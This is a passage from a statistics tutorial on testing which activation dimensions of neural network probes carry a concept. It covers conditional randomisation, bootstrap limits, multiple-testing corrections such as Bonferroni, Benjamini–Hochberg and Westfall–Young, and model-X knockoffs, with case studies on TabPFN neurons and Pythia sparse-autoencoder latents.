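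The conditional randomisation test of Candès and colleagues repairs the permutation test by leaving the labels alone and replacing one column of activations:

1. Work out the distribution of dimension 412 given the other dimensions.
2. For every example, draw a new value of dimension 412 from that distribution, without looking at the label.
3. Refit the probe with the new column and record the statistic.
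4. Repeat K times and compute the p-value as before, with K in place of B.

The artificial column has the same relation to the other dimensions as the real one, but it adds no information about the label beyond what they provide. If the real column adds none either, the two are statistically interchangeable, and the real statistic is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. In the two-dimensional example, each artificial value is 0.9 times the first dimension plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.44. The ridge probe also gives these artificial columns an average coefficient of about 0.225, so the real coefficient no longer stands out.

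Unlike the Wald test, this test works for any statistic, any penalty and any ratio of examples to dimensions. As with other conditional tests, a suppressor will still come out as significant.

The test requires the exact distribution of one dimension given the rest. Candès and colleagues list several situations in which researchers may know this distribution well, including when they have plenty of unlabelled data. A probing researcher can run the model on as much unlabelled text as the budget allows. An obvious way to approximate the distribution is to regress dimension 412 on the others and add random noise to the predictions. But if dimension 412 depends nonlinearly on dimension 97, the artificial columns lose part of that link, and if dimension 97 carries the concept, dimension 412 may look necessary when it isn't. Rogue dimensions with rare extreme values are also hard to imitate with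 normally distributed noise.

In BERT, each dimension is an exact function of the other 767, so every artificial column would be identical to the real one and the p-value would always be 1. The researcher has to drop a few other dimensions first, and the null hypothesis then concerns only the dimensions that remain.

The other drawback is the number of probe fits. Testing 768 dimensions with 15,359 artificial columns each would take nearly 12 million fits, while testing one dimension chosen in advance with 999 fits is manageable. One can also avoid refitting the probe for every artificial column by using a different statistic. For dimension 412, one fits the probe once without that dimension, computes the probe's errors, and uses their correlation with dimension 412 as the statistic. Each artificial column then requires only a new correlation.

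Candès and colleagues also discuss an older fix, by Freedman and Lane (1983), which fits a model without the dimension being tested and shuffles that model's residuals. The method is exact only if the estimated residuals match the true ones, so it depends on having the right model of the label. It also works poorly for yes-or-no labels, because adding shuffled residuals to predicted probabilities doesn't produce zeros and ones.

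### Tokens from the same sentence

All these methods assume that the examples are independent. Tokens from the same sentence are not independent, because they share a topic, an author and a context that the network has mixed into every activation vector.

Suppose we average a quantity over sentences of m tokens each, and any two tokens in a sentence have a correlation of r. The variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent tokens by a factor called the design effect:

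design effect = 1 + (m − 1) r

With 20 tokens per sentence and a correlation of 0.3 between tokens in the same sentence, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so 20,000 tokens have an effective sample size of about 3,000. The true standard error is 2.6 times what a formula for independent examples gives, so an apparent z of 3.2 (p = 0.001) falls to about 1.2 (p = 0.2) when corrected.

Shuffling individual tokens has the same problem, because it destroys the correlation within sentences as well as any link to the label, so the shuffled statistics vary too little. With a design effect of 6.7, a nominal 5% test gives a false positive about 45% of the time.

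How much this matters for a probe also depends on the label. For the association between one dimension and the label, r is the within-sentence correlation of the activations multiplied by that of the labels. Truth and sentiment are usually the same for the whole sentence, so the label's correlation is 1, and if the activations' correlation is 0.3, r is also 0.3. Part of speech changes from word to word. If its within-sentence correlation is 0.05, r is 0.015, the design effect is about 1.3, and 20,000 tokens are equivalent to about 15,600 independent ones.

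The remedy is to shuffle labels by sentence rather than by token. If every token in a sentence has the same label, the researcher shuffles those labels among the sentences. If labels vary within a sentence, the researcher can swap complete label sequences between sentences of equal length. When the sentences come from a smaller number of documents, shuffling by document is safer. Datasets built from templates need the same care, since fifty statements about one city may provide little more information than one.

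Having few units also limits how small the p-value can be, because there are few ways to arrange the labels. With ten documents, five of each label, there are 252 arrangements. Swapping the two labels throughout does not change the absolute value of a coefficient, so at most 126 arrangements give different absolute values. The smallest possible p-value is therefore about 0.008, regardless of how many tokens the documents contain.

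The conditional randomisation test needs a similar adjustment. Candès and colleagues assume independent examples, so when the dataset has several tokens from each sentence, the noise in the artificial column must have the same within-sentence correlation as the noise in the real column.

### The bootstrap

Researchers often use the bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, to estimate how large a coefficient might be, since a p-value doesn't show this. In the pairs bootstrap, they draw n examples at random, with replacement, from the n available, so some appear several times and others not at all. They refit the probe to each of perhaps 1,000 such samples and take the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of a coefficient's values as its 95% interval.

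The residual bootstrap keeps the activations fixed and creates new targets by adding randomly chosen residuals to the original predictions. The equivalent for a logistic probe draws new labels from the predicted probabilities.

When tokens are dependent, the pairs bootstrap should draw whole sentences or documents instead of individual tokens. Running it both ways also gives an estimate of the design effect. If a coefficient's standard deviation is 2.6 times as large when we draw sentences as when we draw tokens, the design effect is 2.6², or about 6.8.

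Both forms of the bootstrap work well when examples vastly outnumber dimensions. Otherwise, the residual bootstrap tends to give intervals that are too narrow, and the pairs bootstrap tends to give intervals that are too wide. El Karoui and Purdom (2016), in *Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?*, simulated linear regressions with 500 independent examples and normally distributed dimensions. With 0.3 dimensions per example, 95% intervals from the residual bootstrap missed the true coefficient 10–15% of the time, and with 0.5 they missed it about 20% of the time. Intervals from the pairs bootstrap almost never missed it at 0.5, because they were 80% wider than necessary. For a 768-dimensional probe, these ratios correspond to 2,560 and 1,536 examples.

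The residual bootstrap gives intervals that are too narrow because a regression with many dimensions fits part of the noise. The residuals then have 1 − p/n times the variance of the true noise, where p is the number of dimensions and n is the number of examples. In least-squares regression, simply rescaling the residuals corrects this. The standard rescaling didn't help for the other loss functions that El Karoui and Purdom tested.

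A pairs bootstrap sample is drawn with replacement and contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, so each refit has fewer distinct examples per dimension than the original probe and its coefficients vary more. If the original dataset has more than about 0.63 dimensions per example, the refitted least-squares coefficients aren't unique. Unpenalised logistic probes can fail with fewer dimensions per example, because their coefficients become infinite when the classes are perfectly separable. Random labels on 768 dimensions are usually separable when there are fewer than about 1,538 distinct examples, so most bootstrap samples from a dataset of fewer than about 2,400 examples would be separable.

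El Karoui and Purdom corrected the pairs bootstrap by reweighting the examples, but the right weights depend on the distribution of the data, and a small error in them made the estimated variance 30% too large. Liang and Ma (2026), in *Diffusion Bootstrap for High-Dimensional Linear Models*, train a diffusion model on the examples and draw new samples from it instead of repeating old ones. In their simulations, the estimated variance was close to correct when the dimensions were independent. It was less accurate when some examples had much larger values than others in every dimension, which is a closer match to real activations. Their theory covers only least-squares regression with more examples than dimensions.

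Clarté, Vandenbroucque and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of Bootstrap and Subsampling in High-dimensional Regularized Regression*, calculated how well resampling methods work for ridge and logistic regression. With fewer examples than dimensions and almost no penalty, both forms of the bootstrap underestimate the variance. The residual bootstrap does so because the regression fits its training data perfectly, leaving no residuals to resample. A well-chosen penalty greatly reduces the error, but the estimates become reliable only when examples far outnumber dimensions.

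The pairs bootstrap also underestimates the bias that a penalty causes. In the two-dimensional example, the second dimension's true coefficient is zero, but a bootstrap interval for its ridge coefficient would run from about 0.20 to 0.25. The interval correctly describes how much the ridge estimate varies, but it isn't evidence that the true coefficient differs from zero.

The bootstrap can also fail for lasso coefficients. It treats the fitted coefficients as the true ones and measures how estimates vary around them. When a true coefficient is exactly zero, its lasso estimate is sometimes zero and sometimes slightly off. Errors that small affect how often lasso sets the coefficient to zero, so the bootstrap gets the distribution of the estimate wrong, and more data doesn't fix this. *Distributional Consistency of Lasso by Perturbation Bootstrap* (Das and Lahiri, 2017) describes a proof by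 Chatterjee and Lahiri (2010) that the residual bootstrap fails in this case.

Resetting small estimates to zero before resampling solves the problem in theory, and Das and Lahiri's method builds on this idea by giving the examples random weights. But in their simulations, the method's two-sided 90% intervals contained the true coefficient only 60–89% of the time.

For most probes it's safer to split the sample and bootstrap only the small, unpenalised probe fitted to the second half, because none of these problems is serious for that probe.

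### Stability selection

Lasso probes raise the question of whether the same dimensions would survive in another sample. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, turned this question into a procedure with an error guarantee:

1. Draw a random half of the examples, without replacement.
2. Fit a lasso with a penalty that keeps about q dimensions.
3. Repeat, typically 100 times, and record how often the lasso selects each dimension.
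4. Keep the dimensions whose selection frequency is at least a threshold π, such as 0.9.

If V is the number of noise dimensions that get through, its expected value satisfies

E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1) p)

The bound follows from a short argument. Suppose lasso selects a given noise dimension on a random half of the data with probability q/p, as it would if it picked dimensions at random. The two halves of a split share no examples, so lasso selects that dimension on both halves with probability (q/p)². If lasso selects a dimension on at least 90% of all halves, it misses it on at most 10% of them. These misses affect at most 20% of the splits, so lasso selects the dimension on both halves of at least 80% of the splits, which is 2π − 1 for π = 0.9. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a noise dimension reaches this level is at most (q/p)² / (2π − 1). Multiplying by the number of noise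 dimensions, which is at most p, gives the bound.

With 768 dimensions, q = 20 and π = 0.9, the bound is 400 / (0.8 × 768), or 0.65 expected false positives. Reducing the bound to 0.05 would mean keeping only five dimensions in each fit. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) recommends choosing q large enough to include all the dimensions with a signal, but such a strict bound can make that impossible.

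The argument assumes that lasso does no worse than guessing and that it is equally likely to select any noise dimension. The second assumption is doubtful for activations, because lasso will select a noise dimension that has a correlation of 0.9 with a strong dimension far more often than an isolated one. According to *Loss-guided Stability Selection* (2022), Shah and Samworth removed both assumptions. Their bound, in *Variable selection with error control* (2011), limits the expected number of dimensions that pass stability selection even though lasso rarely selects them. This guarantee is weaker, because lasso can have a high probability of selecting a dimension whose true coefficient is zero.

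Redundancy causes the opposite error. If five dimensions are nearly identical and lasso picks a different one each time, each has a selection frequency of about 20% and none reaches the threshold, even if their shared signal is strong. Counting how often lasso selects at least one member of the group avoids this. The subsamples should again consist of whole documents, or the two halves of a split won't be independent.

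### Stability across random seeds

Researchers often train a probe with several random seeds and report that the same dimensions get the largest weights. This is not a significance test, because every seed uses the same data. If dimension 412 correlates with the labels in this sample by chance, every fit will reflect that correlation.

Averaging a probe's coefficients over more random seeds can shrink the error bar to zero without reducing the sampling error. For example, the loss of a logistic probe with a ridge penalty has a single minimum, so if the fit converges, the coefficients are the same whatever the starting point. A coefficient of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.02 will be 0.05 for every seed. The coefficients of a probe trained on one fixed set of shuffled labels will also be the same for every seed, even though they are meaningless by construction.

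The seed affects a probe's weights when the optimiser stops early, or when the seed also chooses the training examples. Pahde and colleagues note that the weights of linear classifiers are sensitive to the seed, particularly when data are scarce. Gao, Zhu and colleagues tested probes in language models by dropping a random 20% of the training data each time. Their test is closer to a measure of sampling error, though any two of their training sets still shared most of their examples.

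Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, provide the most systematic measurements of how much coefficients vary with the choice of random examples. They trained linear classifiers to separate a fixed set of concept examples from N random examples, with N between 10 and 300. For each N, they trained 50 classifiers on different random examples and summed the variances of all the coefficients. This total fell roughly in proportion to 1/N for images, tables, text and image-text combinations. The text models included BERT and SmolLM2-1.7B. The starting point, optimiser and penalty changed the amount of variation but not the trend. Coefficients computed as differences between class means varied least for a given amount of computation.

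These results are useful for deciding how many random examples to collect, but they cover only part of the uncertainty. The concept examples stay the same in every run, and a typical concept in the image dataset used has only about 50 examples. If those images share some irrelevant feature, such as a dark background, its effect appears in all 50 classifiers and doesn't shrink as N grows. Estimating the full sampling error would require resampling the concept examples as well.

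Wenkmann and Garreau also examined the TCAV score, which is the share of a class's examples for which moving the activations along the concept vector raises the network's score for that class. In most settings its variance stopped falling as N grew. They attribute this to examples with a sensitivity close to zero, whose sign changes from run to run even when the vector is nearly constant. Similarly, if a probe coefficient's true value is zero, an unpenalised estimate will be positive in about half of all samples, however large the samples are.

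Researchers usually reduce the noise from the random examples by averaging the TCAV score over many runs, then apply a t-test to the results. But the runs share their concept examples, so adding runs can shrink the p-value without adding any evidence about the concept.

Retraining the network itself with another seed can show whether such networks generally learn to represent tense, but it can't confirm a claim about dimension 412, because dimension 412 in the new network has no particular connection to dimension 412 in the old network. Researchers can compare the two networks' probes by accuracy or by how many dimensions each needs, but not by which dimensions they select.

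## Correcting for hundreds or thousands of tested dimensions

A researcher who tests all 768 dimensions in a BERT layer at a cut-off of 0.05 should expect about 38 significant results even if none of the dimensions is related to the label. Under the same assumption, testing 12 layers for ten grammatical properties takes 92,160 tests and produces about 4,600 false positives. Neuroscientists met this problem earlier. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a brain scan of a dead fish that was meant to show why researchers should correct for multiple tests.

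Correlation between dimensions doesn't change the expected number of false positives, but it makes them cluster. If the 768 dimensions were 96 groups of eight identical copies, false positives would occur eight at a time. One dataset might then have very few and another far more than the expected 38.

### Which tests to count

Statisticians call the set of tests that share one error guarantee a family. It should contain every test from which the researcher could have picked the result:

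| Claim | Tests in the family |
|---|---|
| Dimension 412 in layer 8 is associated with tense (dimension and layer chosen in advance) | 1 |
| The best dimension for tense in layer 8 | 768 |
| The best dimension for tense in any of 12 layers | 9,216 |
| The best dimensions for ten properties in any of 12 layers | 92,160 |

The correction should also count unreported tests. If a researcher probed 15 properties and wrote up only the ten with clear results, the family still includes the tests for all 15, for a total of 138,240. Trying five penalty settings and keeping the one with the most striking coefficient also gives every dimension five chances to produce a large coefficient. Multiplying the number of tests by five is a valid correction, but it is conservative because the five fits are nearly the same.

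A study can treat each property as its own family if each is a separate claim. Readers then need to know that the 5% applies to each property separately. With ten unrelated properties, the chance that at least one has a false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

In *The Tangled Web They Weave*, Bleher (2026) suppresses groups of neurons in very small networks and tests which other neurons respond. Bleher corrects for multiple tests separately at each group size and acknowledges that this does not control the error rate across all group sizes, input sets and networks.

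### Bonferroni and Holm

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive among all m tests. The Bonferroni method keeps it at or below α by rejecting only p-values of at most α/m. Each true null hypothesis then has a probability of at most α/m of being rejected. There are at most m true nulls, so the probability of rejecting any of them is at most the sum of these probabilities, which is at most α. This bound holds whether or not the tests are independent.

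For 768 tests and α = 0.05, the p-value cut-off is 0.000065, which requires a z-score of about 3.99 instead of the 1.96 needed for a single test. For 92,160 tests, the required z-score is about 5.01. To keep 80% power for the same effect, a researcher needs about three times as many examples for 768 tests as for one, and about 4.4 times as many for 92,160. Going from one layer and one property to the whole search therefore requires less than 50% more data, which is manageable if labelled text is easy to get.

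Holm's method is never stricter than Bonferroni and gives the same guarantee. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), the next with α/(m − 2), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its cut-off. Each correct rejection leaves fewer null hypotheses that could be true, so the cut-off can rise. With hundreds of tests the gain is tiny. After ten rejections out of 768, Holm's cut-off is only 1.3% higher than Bonferroni's.

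Both methods rely on very small p-values being accurate. Ordinary logistic regression produces far too many very small p-values when there are few examples relative to the number of dimensions, and correcting for multiple tests cannot fix this.

With too few inputs, some tests also can't produce a p-value small enough to pass the corrected threshold. Bleher notes that the one-sided signed-rank test, applied to n inputs, never gives a p-value below 2⁻ⁿ. With 768 tests and a Bonferroni correction at 0.05, no result can be significant with fewer than 14 inputs, however strong the effect.

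### The false discovery rate

A researcher who names a single "tense neuron" should worry about any false positive, but one who wants a list of candidates for further experiments can usually tolerate a few. The false discovery proportion is the share of false positives among the dimensions selected in one dataset, and the false discovery rate is its average over repeated datasets.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method keeps the false discovery rate, the average share of false positives among the rejected hypotheses, at or below a chosen level q, under conditions described below. The analyst sorts the p-values from all m tests in ascending order, finds the largest rank k whose p-value is at most kq/m, and rejects every hypothesis up to that rank. This threshold follows from the number of false positives to expect. A cut-off of t lets through at most mt on average, so if k dimensions pass, the estimated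 share of errors is mt/k, and setting this equal to q gives t = kq/m. With 60 discoveries among 768 tests, the cut-off at q = 0.05 is 0.0039, which is 60 times Bonferroni's.

The Benjamini–Yekutieli method divides all these cut-offs by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. This sum is 2.72 for eight tests and 7.22 for 768.

Here are all four methods on eight p-values, with α and q both 0.05. A tick means that the method rejects the null hypothesis:

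| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg | Benjamini–Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0063 ✓ | 0.0063 ✓ | 0.0063 ✓ | 0.0023 ✓ |
| 2 | 0.0068 | 0.0063 | 0.0071 ✓ | 0.0125 ✓ | 0.0046 |
| 3 | 0.0120 | 0.0063 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 ✓ | 0.0069 |
| 4 | 0.0280 | 0.0063 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 ✓ | 0.0092 |
| 5 | 0.0300 | 0.0063 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 ✓ | 0.0115 |
| 6 | 0.0450 | 0.0063 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 | 0.0138 |
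| 7 | 0.3800 | 0.0063 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 | 0.0161 |
| 8 | 0.7400 | 0.0063 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 0.0184 |

Six of the p-values are below 0.05. After correction, one remains significant under Bonferroni and Benjamini–Yekutieli, two under Holm and five under Benjamini–Hochberg. The fourth-smallest p-value is above its own Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off, but the method still rejects that null hypothesis because the fifth-smallest is below its cut-off.

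Benjamini–Yekutieli can be stricter than Bonferroni. With 768 tests, its cut-off for the kth-smallest p-value is k/7.22 times Bonferroni's, so it is more lenient only from the eighth-smallest p-value onward.

Pooling tests can hide errors because the false discovery rate is a share of all discoveries. Suppose a researcher applies Benjamini–Hochberg at a 5% rate to 12 layers at once and 8,000 of the 9,216 dimensions pass, which is quite possible with a large dataset. The p-value cut-off is then about 0.043. If one layer has no real associations, about 33 of its 768 dimensions will still pass. All of that layer's discoveries are false, but they make up only 0.4% of the full list, well below the 5% target.

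Redundancy has a similar effect. Suppose 40 dimensions that track the same signal pass the test, and four others pass by chance. Then 4 of the 44 selected dimensions, or 9%, are errors. But if we count signals instead, the 40 dimensions are one finding, and four of the five findings are false. Candès and colleagues describe this mismatch in genetics, where researchers test single variants but interpret the results in terms of regions of the genome.

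### What dependence does to the guarantees

| Method | What it limits | Dependence it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni, Holm | Probability of any false positive | Any |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | Average share of false positives | Independence, or a form of positive dependence |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | Average share of false positives | Any |

The positive dependence in the table means, roughly, that when the p-value of a true null is larger, the other p-values tend to be larger too. One-sided tests on normally distributed data meet this condition if no correlations are negative. Tests on activations are usually two-sided, and some dimensions correlate positively while others correlate negatively, so the proof that assumes positive dependence doesn't cover these tests.

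For about twenty years, statisticians widely believed that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controlled the false discovery rate for correlated two-sided normal tests. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) disproved this with a counterexample found by GPT-5.6 Pro. In it, 96% of the hypotheses are true nulls, and one hidden factor shifts their test statistics in the opposite direction to the real signals. At a nominal level of 1%, the false discovery rate exceeds 1.04% with enough tests.

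That excess is too small to matter in practice, but larger ones are possible. *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* (Lei, 2026) constructs models in which the rate reaches about 6.3% at a nominal 5% and 12.1% at a nominal 10%. *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence* (Wei, 2026) proves an upper bound that doesn't grow with the number of tests. For two-sided tests at a nominal 5%, that bound is 41%. The older bound of Benjamini and Yekutieli rises from 36% for 768 tests to 67% for the 348,160 feedforward neurons of Gemma 3 4B. The worst-case rate is probably much closer to Lei's figure than to these bounds, but nobody has proved this for all correlation matrices.

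A more practical worry is how much the share of false positives varies between datasets. Sun (2026), in *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*, simulated 10,000 tests at a nominal rate of 10%, with 90% true nulls. When the tests had a root-mean-square correlation of 0.1, the average share of false positives was still 9%, as expected, but its standard deviation was about 5 percentage points, compared with about 1 for independent tests. A list with a nominal rate of 10% could therefore easily contain 15% false positives or almost none.

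Sun's theory covers cases where the method rejects a sizeable fraction of the hypotheses. More generally, Candès and colleagues warn that correlation between tests can make the distribution of the share of false discoveries very skewed. Most datasets then yield no false discoveries, perhaps because they yield no discoveries at all, but when there are discoveries, the share that are false may be much higher than the nominal level.

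A researcher can estimate the typical correlation between marginal test statistics before running any tests, using only the stored activations. If the label is unrelated to two dimensions, their test statistics have about the same correlation as the dimensions themselves.

### The maximum statistic

A permutation test needs at least 15,359 shuffles to pass a Bonferroni correction over 768 tests. The method of Westfall and Young gets by with far fewer, because it corrects for all the tests within each shuffle:

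1. Compute the statistic for every dimension with the real labels, for example the absolute correlation.
2. Shuffle the labels, by sentence or document if necessary, and recompute all 768 statistics. Record only the largest.
3. Repeat this 999 times.
4. For each dimension, count the shuffles whose largest statistic is at least as large as that dimension's real one. Add 1 and divide by 1,000.

The resulting p-value already accounts for all 768 tests, so the researcher can compare it directly with 0.05. *Permutation in genetic association studies with covariates* (2016) uses the same count, including the added 1, to find a single cut-off for all statistics. 999 shuffles are enough, as with a single test.

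The method also gains power when dimensions are correlated. In the earlier example of 96 groups of eight identical copies, Bonferroni sets the cut-off at a z-score of 3.99 because it counts 768 separate chances of an error. The largest shuffled statistic comes from only 96 distinct values, so its 95th percentile is about 3.46. Shuffling gives this lower cut-off without anyone having to specify the groups. *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (2011) proves that, under certain conditions such as dependence within limited blocks, the cut-off approaches the best one possible.

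The statistics must be on a common scale. With raw differences between class means, a few dimensions with huge variance would produce nearly every maximum, and no ordinary dimension could pass. The search can cover several layers or penalties, as long as every shuffle repeats the whole search and records the largest statistic found anywhere. This works well for the five penalty settings, because near-identical fits hardly raise the maximum.

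The method's guarantee depends on a condition called subset pivotality, which requires the statistics of the true nulls to have the same joint distribution whether or not the other null hypotheses are true. *Selection of a Model of Cerebral Activity for fMRI Group Data Analysis* (2010) gives a short proof that this is enough. An error occurs when the largest statistic among the true nulls exceeds the cut-off. Under subset pivotality, this is as likely as it would be if every null hypothesis were true. In that case, the largest of all 768 statistics exceeds the cut-off at most 5% of the time, so the largest among the true nulls does too.

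Marginal tests easily meet the condition because the correlation between dimension 97 and the label, for example, doesn't involve dimension 412. If a group of dimensions is jointly independent of the label, shuffling the labels reproduces the joint distribution of their correlations, regardless of how the remaining dimensions relate to the label.

Coefficients from one jointly fitted probe don't have this property. In the earlier example of two correlated dimensions, ridge gave the second some of the first one's weight, and shuffling the labels removed that shared weight. The shuffled maximum therefore shows how large the largest coefficient gets when no dimension has signal to share, and the guarantee holds only in that case. Statisticians call this weak control, as opposed to strong control, which covers any mix of true and false null hypotheses.

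*High-dimensional simultaneous inference with the bootstrap* (2016) describes a way around this problem for regression coefficients. The method replaces the penalised coefficients with debiased ones, divides each by its standard error, and uses the bootstrap instead of shuffling. Subset pivotality then holds approximately in large samples. However, the debiased lasso assumes that very few true coefficients are nonzero, which is probably false for dense activations.

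### A neuron search in TabPFN

A recent search for single-concept neurons shows how a correction can determine a result in advance. In *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, Knauer and Rodner (2026) used TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, to predict four outcomes from hospital emergency records. They looked for neurons that respond to one type of diagnosis. TabPFN has 12 layers of 192 neurons, which gave them 2,304 candidates.

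They measured the association between each neuron and each diagnosis by mutual information, which is zero when the two are independent. They then turned it into two scores:

- **Saliency** depends on the neuron's rank. If it has the 7th strongest association with a diagnosis among 2,304 neurons, its p-value is 7/2,304 and its "surprisal" is the negative logarithm of that, or 5.80.
- **Selectivity** is the neuron's surprisal for one diagnosis divided by its total surprisal for all C diagnoses. Under the null hypothesis, the p-value of a selectivity s is (1 − s)^(C − 1).

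For each outcome, Knauer and Rodner picked the pair with the best balance of the two scores. They multiplied the smaller of its two p-values by 2NC, where N is the number of neurons. This is a Bonferroni correction for two tests on each of N × C pairs.

| Outcome to predict | Diagnosis group | Surprisal | Selectivity | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | Congenital conditions | 6.13 | 0.73 | 0.0000021 |
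| Hospitalisation | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.62 | 0.0057 |
| Death in hospital | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Death or intensive care | Transport accidents | 7.74 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Two of the four pairs were significant, but only because of their selectivity. The smallest possible saliency p-value is 1/N, for a neuron ranked first. The correction multiplies this by 2NC, giving 2C, which is at least 2 however strong the association, so no saliency p-value can be significant after correction. The last neuron in the table ranks first among all 2,304 for its diagnosis, yet its corrected p-value is 1.00. The second and third have identical surprisals, but only one is significant. Knauer and Rodner acknowledge this problem with saliency in their limitations, but their abstract still describes the neurons as showing "statistically significant saliency and selectivity".

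A neuron's rank works poorly as a p-value. Some neuron always ranks first, even if the diagnoses are random, so a rank of 1 is no evidence that the neuron carries any information. And if 500 neurons all tracked a diagnosis closely, the lowest-ranked of them would still have a p-value of 0.22.

The selectivity result is better supported, but its formula assumes that a neuron's surprisals for different diagnoses are independent, which is doubtful when diagnoses share patients and symptoms. The correction also covers only one outcome at a time. Multiplying by four for the four outcomes leaves both results significant, with p-values of 0.0000084 for intensive care and 0.023 for hospitalisation. Knauer and Rodner also defined diagnoses at three levels of detail. If those count as separate searches, the factor is 12, the hospitalisation p-value rises to 0.068, and only the intensive care result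 remains significant. That result still depends on the independence assumption.

The maximum statistic would have been a fair test of saliency. One would shuffle the diagnoses among patients, recompute the mutual information between every neuron and every diagnosis, standardise each value for how common the diagnosis is, and record the largest. After 999 shuffles, a neuron whose own standardised value exceeds 99% of these maxima can be called significantly associated with its diagnosis.

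### Model-X knockoffs

All the methods so far start from p-values or from shuffled labels. For conditional associations, valid p-values can be hard to get, and the conditional randomisation test may need millions of fits. Candès and colleagues control the false discovery rate without p-values, by giving every dimension a decoy to compete against:

1. Without looking at the labels, generate a knockoff copy of each dimension. If you swap any set of dimensions with their copies, the joint distribution of all the columns must stay the same. The copy of dimension 412 therefore has the same correlation with dimension 97 as the original has.
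2. Fit one probe, usually a lasso, on the originals and copies together. For BERT this means 1,536 columns.
3. For each dimension, compute W = |b| − |b̃|, where b is the coefficient of the original and b̃ is the coefficient of the copy.
4. Find the smallest t above zero for which (1 + the number of dimensions with W ≤ −t) / (the number with W ≥ t) is at most q. Call it τ.
5. Select the dimensions with W ≥ τ.

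The method works because a dimension that adds nothing to the others is interchangeable with its copy, so its W is as likely to be negative as positive. Candès and colleagues prove that the signs of W for all such dimensions behave like independent coin flips, whatever the sizes of W. The number of dimensions with W at or below −t is therefore a slightly pessimistic estimate of the number of false positives at or above t. Adding 1 to this count gives a version called knockoff+, whose guarantee is exact for any number of examples.

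Suppose twelve dimensions have W values of 2.1, 1.7, 1.4, 1.2, 0.9, 0.8, −0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1, and q is 0.2. At t = 0.8, six dimensions are at or above t and none is at or below −t, so the ratio is (1 + 0)/6, or 0.17. At t = 0.6, one dimension is at or below −t, and the ratio rises to (1 + 1)/6, or 0.33. The ratio stays above 0.2 for every smaller t, so the threshold is 0.8 and the method selects six dimensions.

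Because of the added 1, the ratio can't be lower than 1 divided by the number of dimensions selected. The method therefore selects either no dimensions or at least ten at q = 0.1, and either none or at least twenty at q = 0.05, which makes it poorly suited to finding a single neuron.

In return, the guarantee holds for any number of dimensions and any relation between the activations and the label. The researcher can tune the penalty on the same data, as long as the tuning treats originals and copies alike. Like any conditional test, the method may select suppressors.

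The copies are hard to make because the guarantee requires knowing the exact joint distribution of the activations. If the activations are normally distributed, the covariance matrix is enough. Each copy then has the same covariance with every other dimension as its original does, and its covariance with the original is lower than the original's variance by an amount s. A larger s makes the copy easier to tell from the original, which gives the test more power.

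The simplest construction uses the same s for every standardised dimension. This s can be at most 1 or twice the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, whichever is lower. That eigenvalue is the variance in the direction where the activations vary least. With many correlated dimensions, it is close to zero, so s must be too, which makes the copies almost identical to the originals and every W close to zero. Candès and colleagues recommend choosing a separate s for each dimension by numerical optimisation, which usually gives more power.

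Even that doesn't help in a BERT layer, because each dimension is an exact function of the other 767. The smallest eigenvalue is therefore zero, so s must be zero for every dimension. The copies are then identical to the originals, and the method can't select anything until the researcher leaves out at least one dimension.

### Knockoffs on sparse autoencoder latents

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, brought this method to language models, using Pythia-70M. The label was whether a film-review sentence was positive or negative. A sparse autoencoder re-expressed the residual stream at layer 3 as 32,768 latents. Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation, recorded them on 4,096 sentences, and generated copies with the equal-s construction. A lasso probe on the 1,024 columns of latents and copies gave the W values. At q = 0.1, the threshold was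 0.158 and the method selected 129 latents.

The rule requires that 1 plus the number of latents at or below −0.158, divided by the 129 selected, be at most 10%. At most 11 latents can therefore lie there, since a twelfth would raise the ratio to 13/129, just over 10%. The paper lists the five lowest values, which run from −0.445 to −0.297 and are consistent with this limit.

For several reasons, the evidence does not fully support Enkhbayar's conclusions that about a quarter of the 512 latents carry information about sentiment, that the rest are noise or spurious, and that researchers can report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives".

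The paper generates copies of the latents as if they were normally distributed. But a latent in a sparse autoencoder is exactly zero on many inputs and positive on the rest. Latent 26371, which has the third-largest W, is active on only 5.2% of sentences. A copy made with normal noise is almost never exactly zero, so it isn't interchangeable with the original, and the coin-flip property is no longer proven. The copies also match only the correlations between latents. A latent with no information of its own may therefore beat its copy just because it depends nonlinearly on an informative one. Candès and colleagues found that approximate copies worked well in their experiments, which included genetic data, but sparse latents are a different case.

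The study generated its random copies with a single seed. A different seed would change every W and probably the threshold. The latents with W near 0.158 might well drop out, while the top one, at 1.553, would probably stay. Repeating the analysis with 50 seeds and reporting how often each latent is selected would show which of the 129 are stable.

Even with perfect copies, the 10% false discovery rate is an average over repeated experiments, so the share of errors in this list of 129 could be 5% or 20%.

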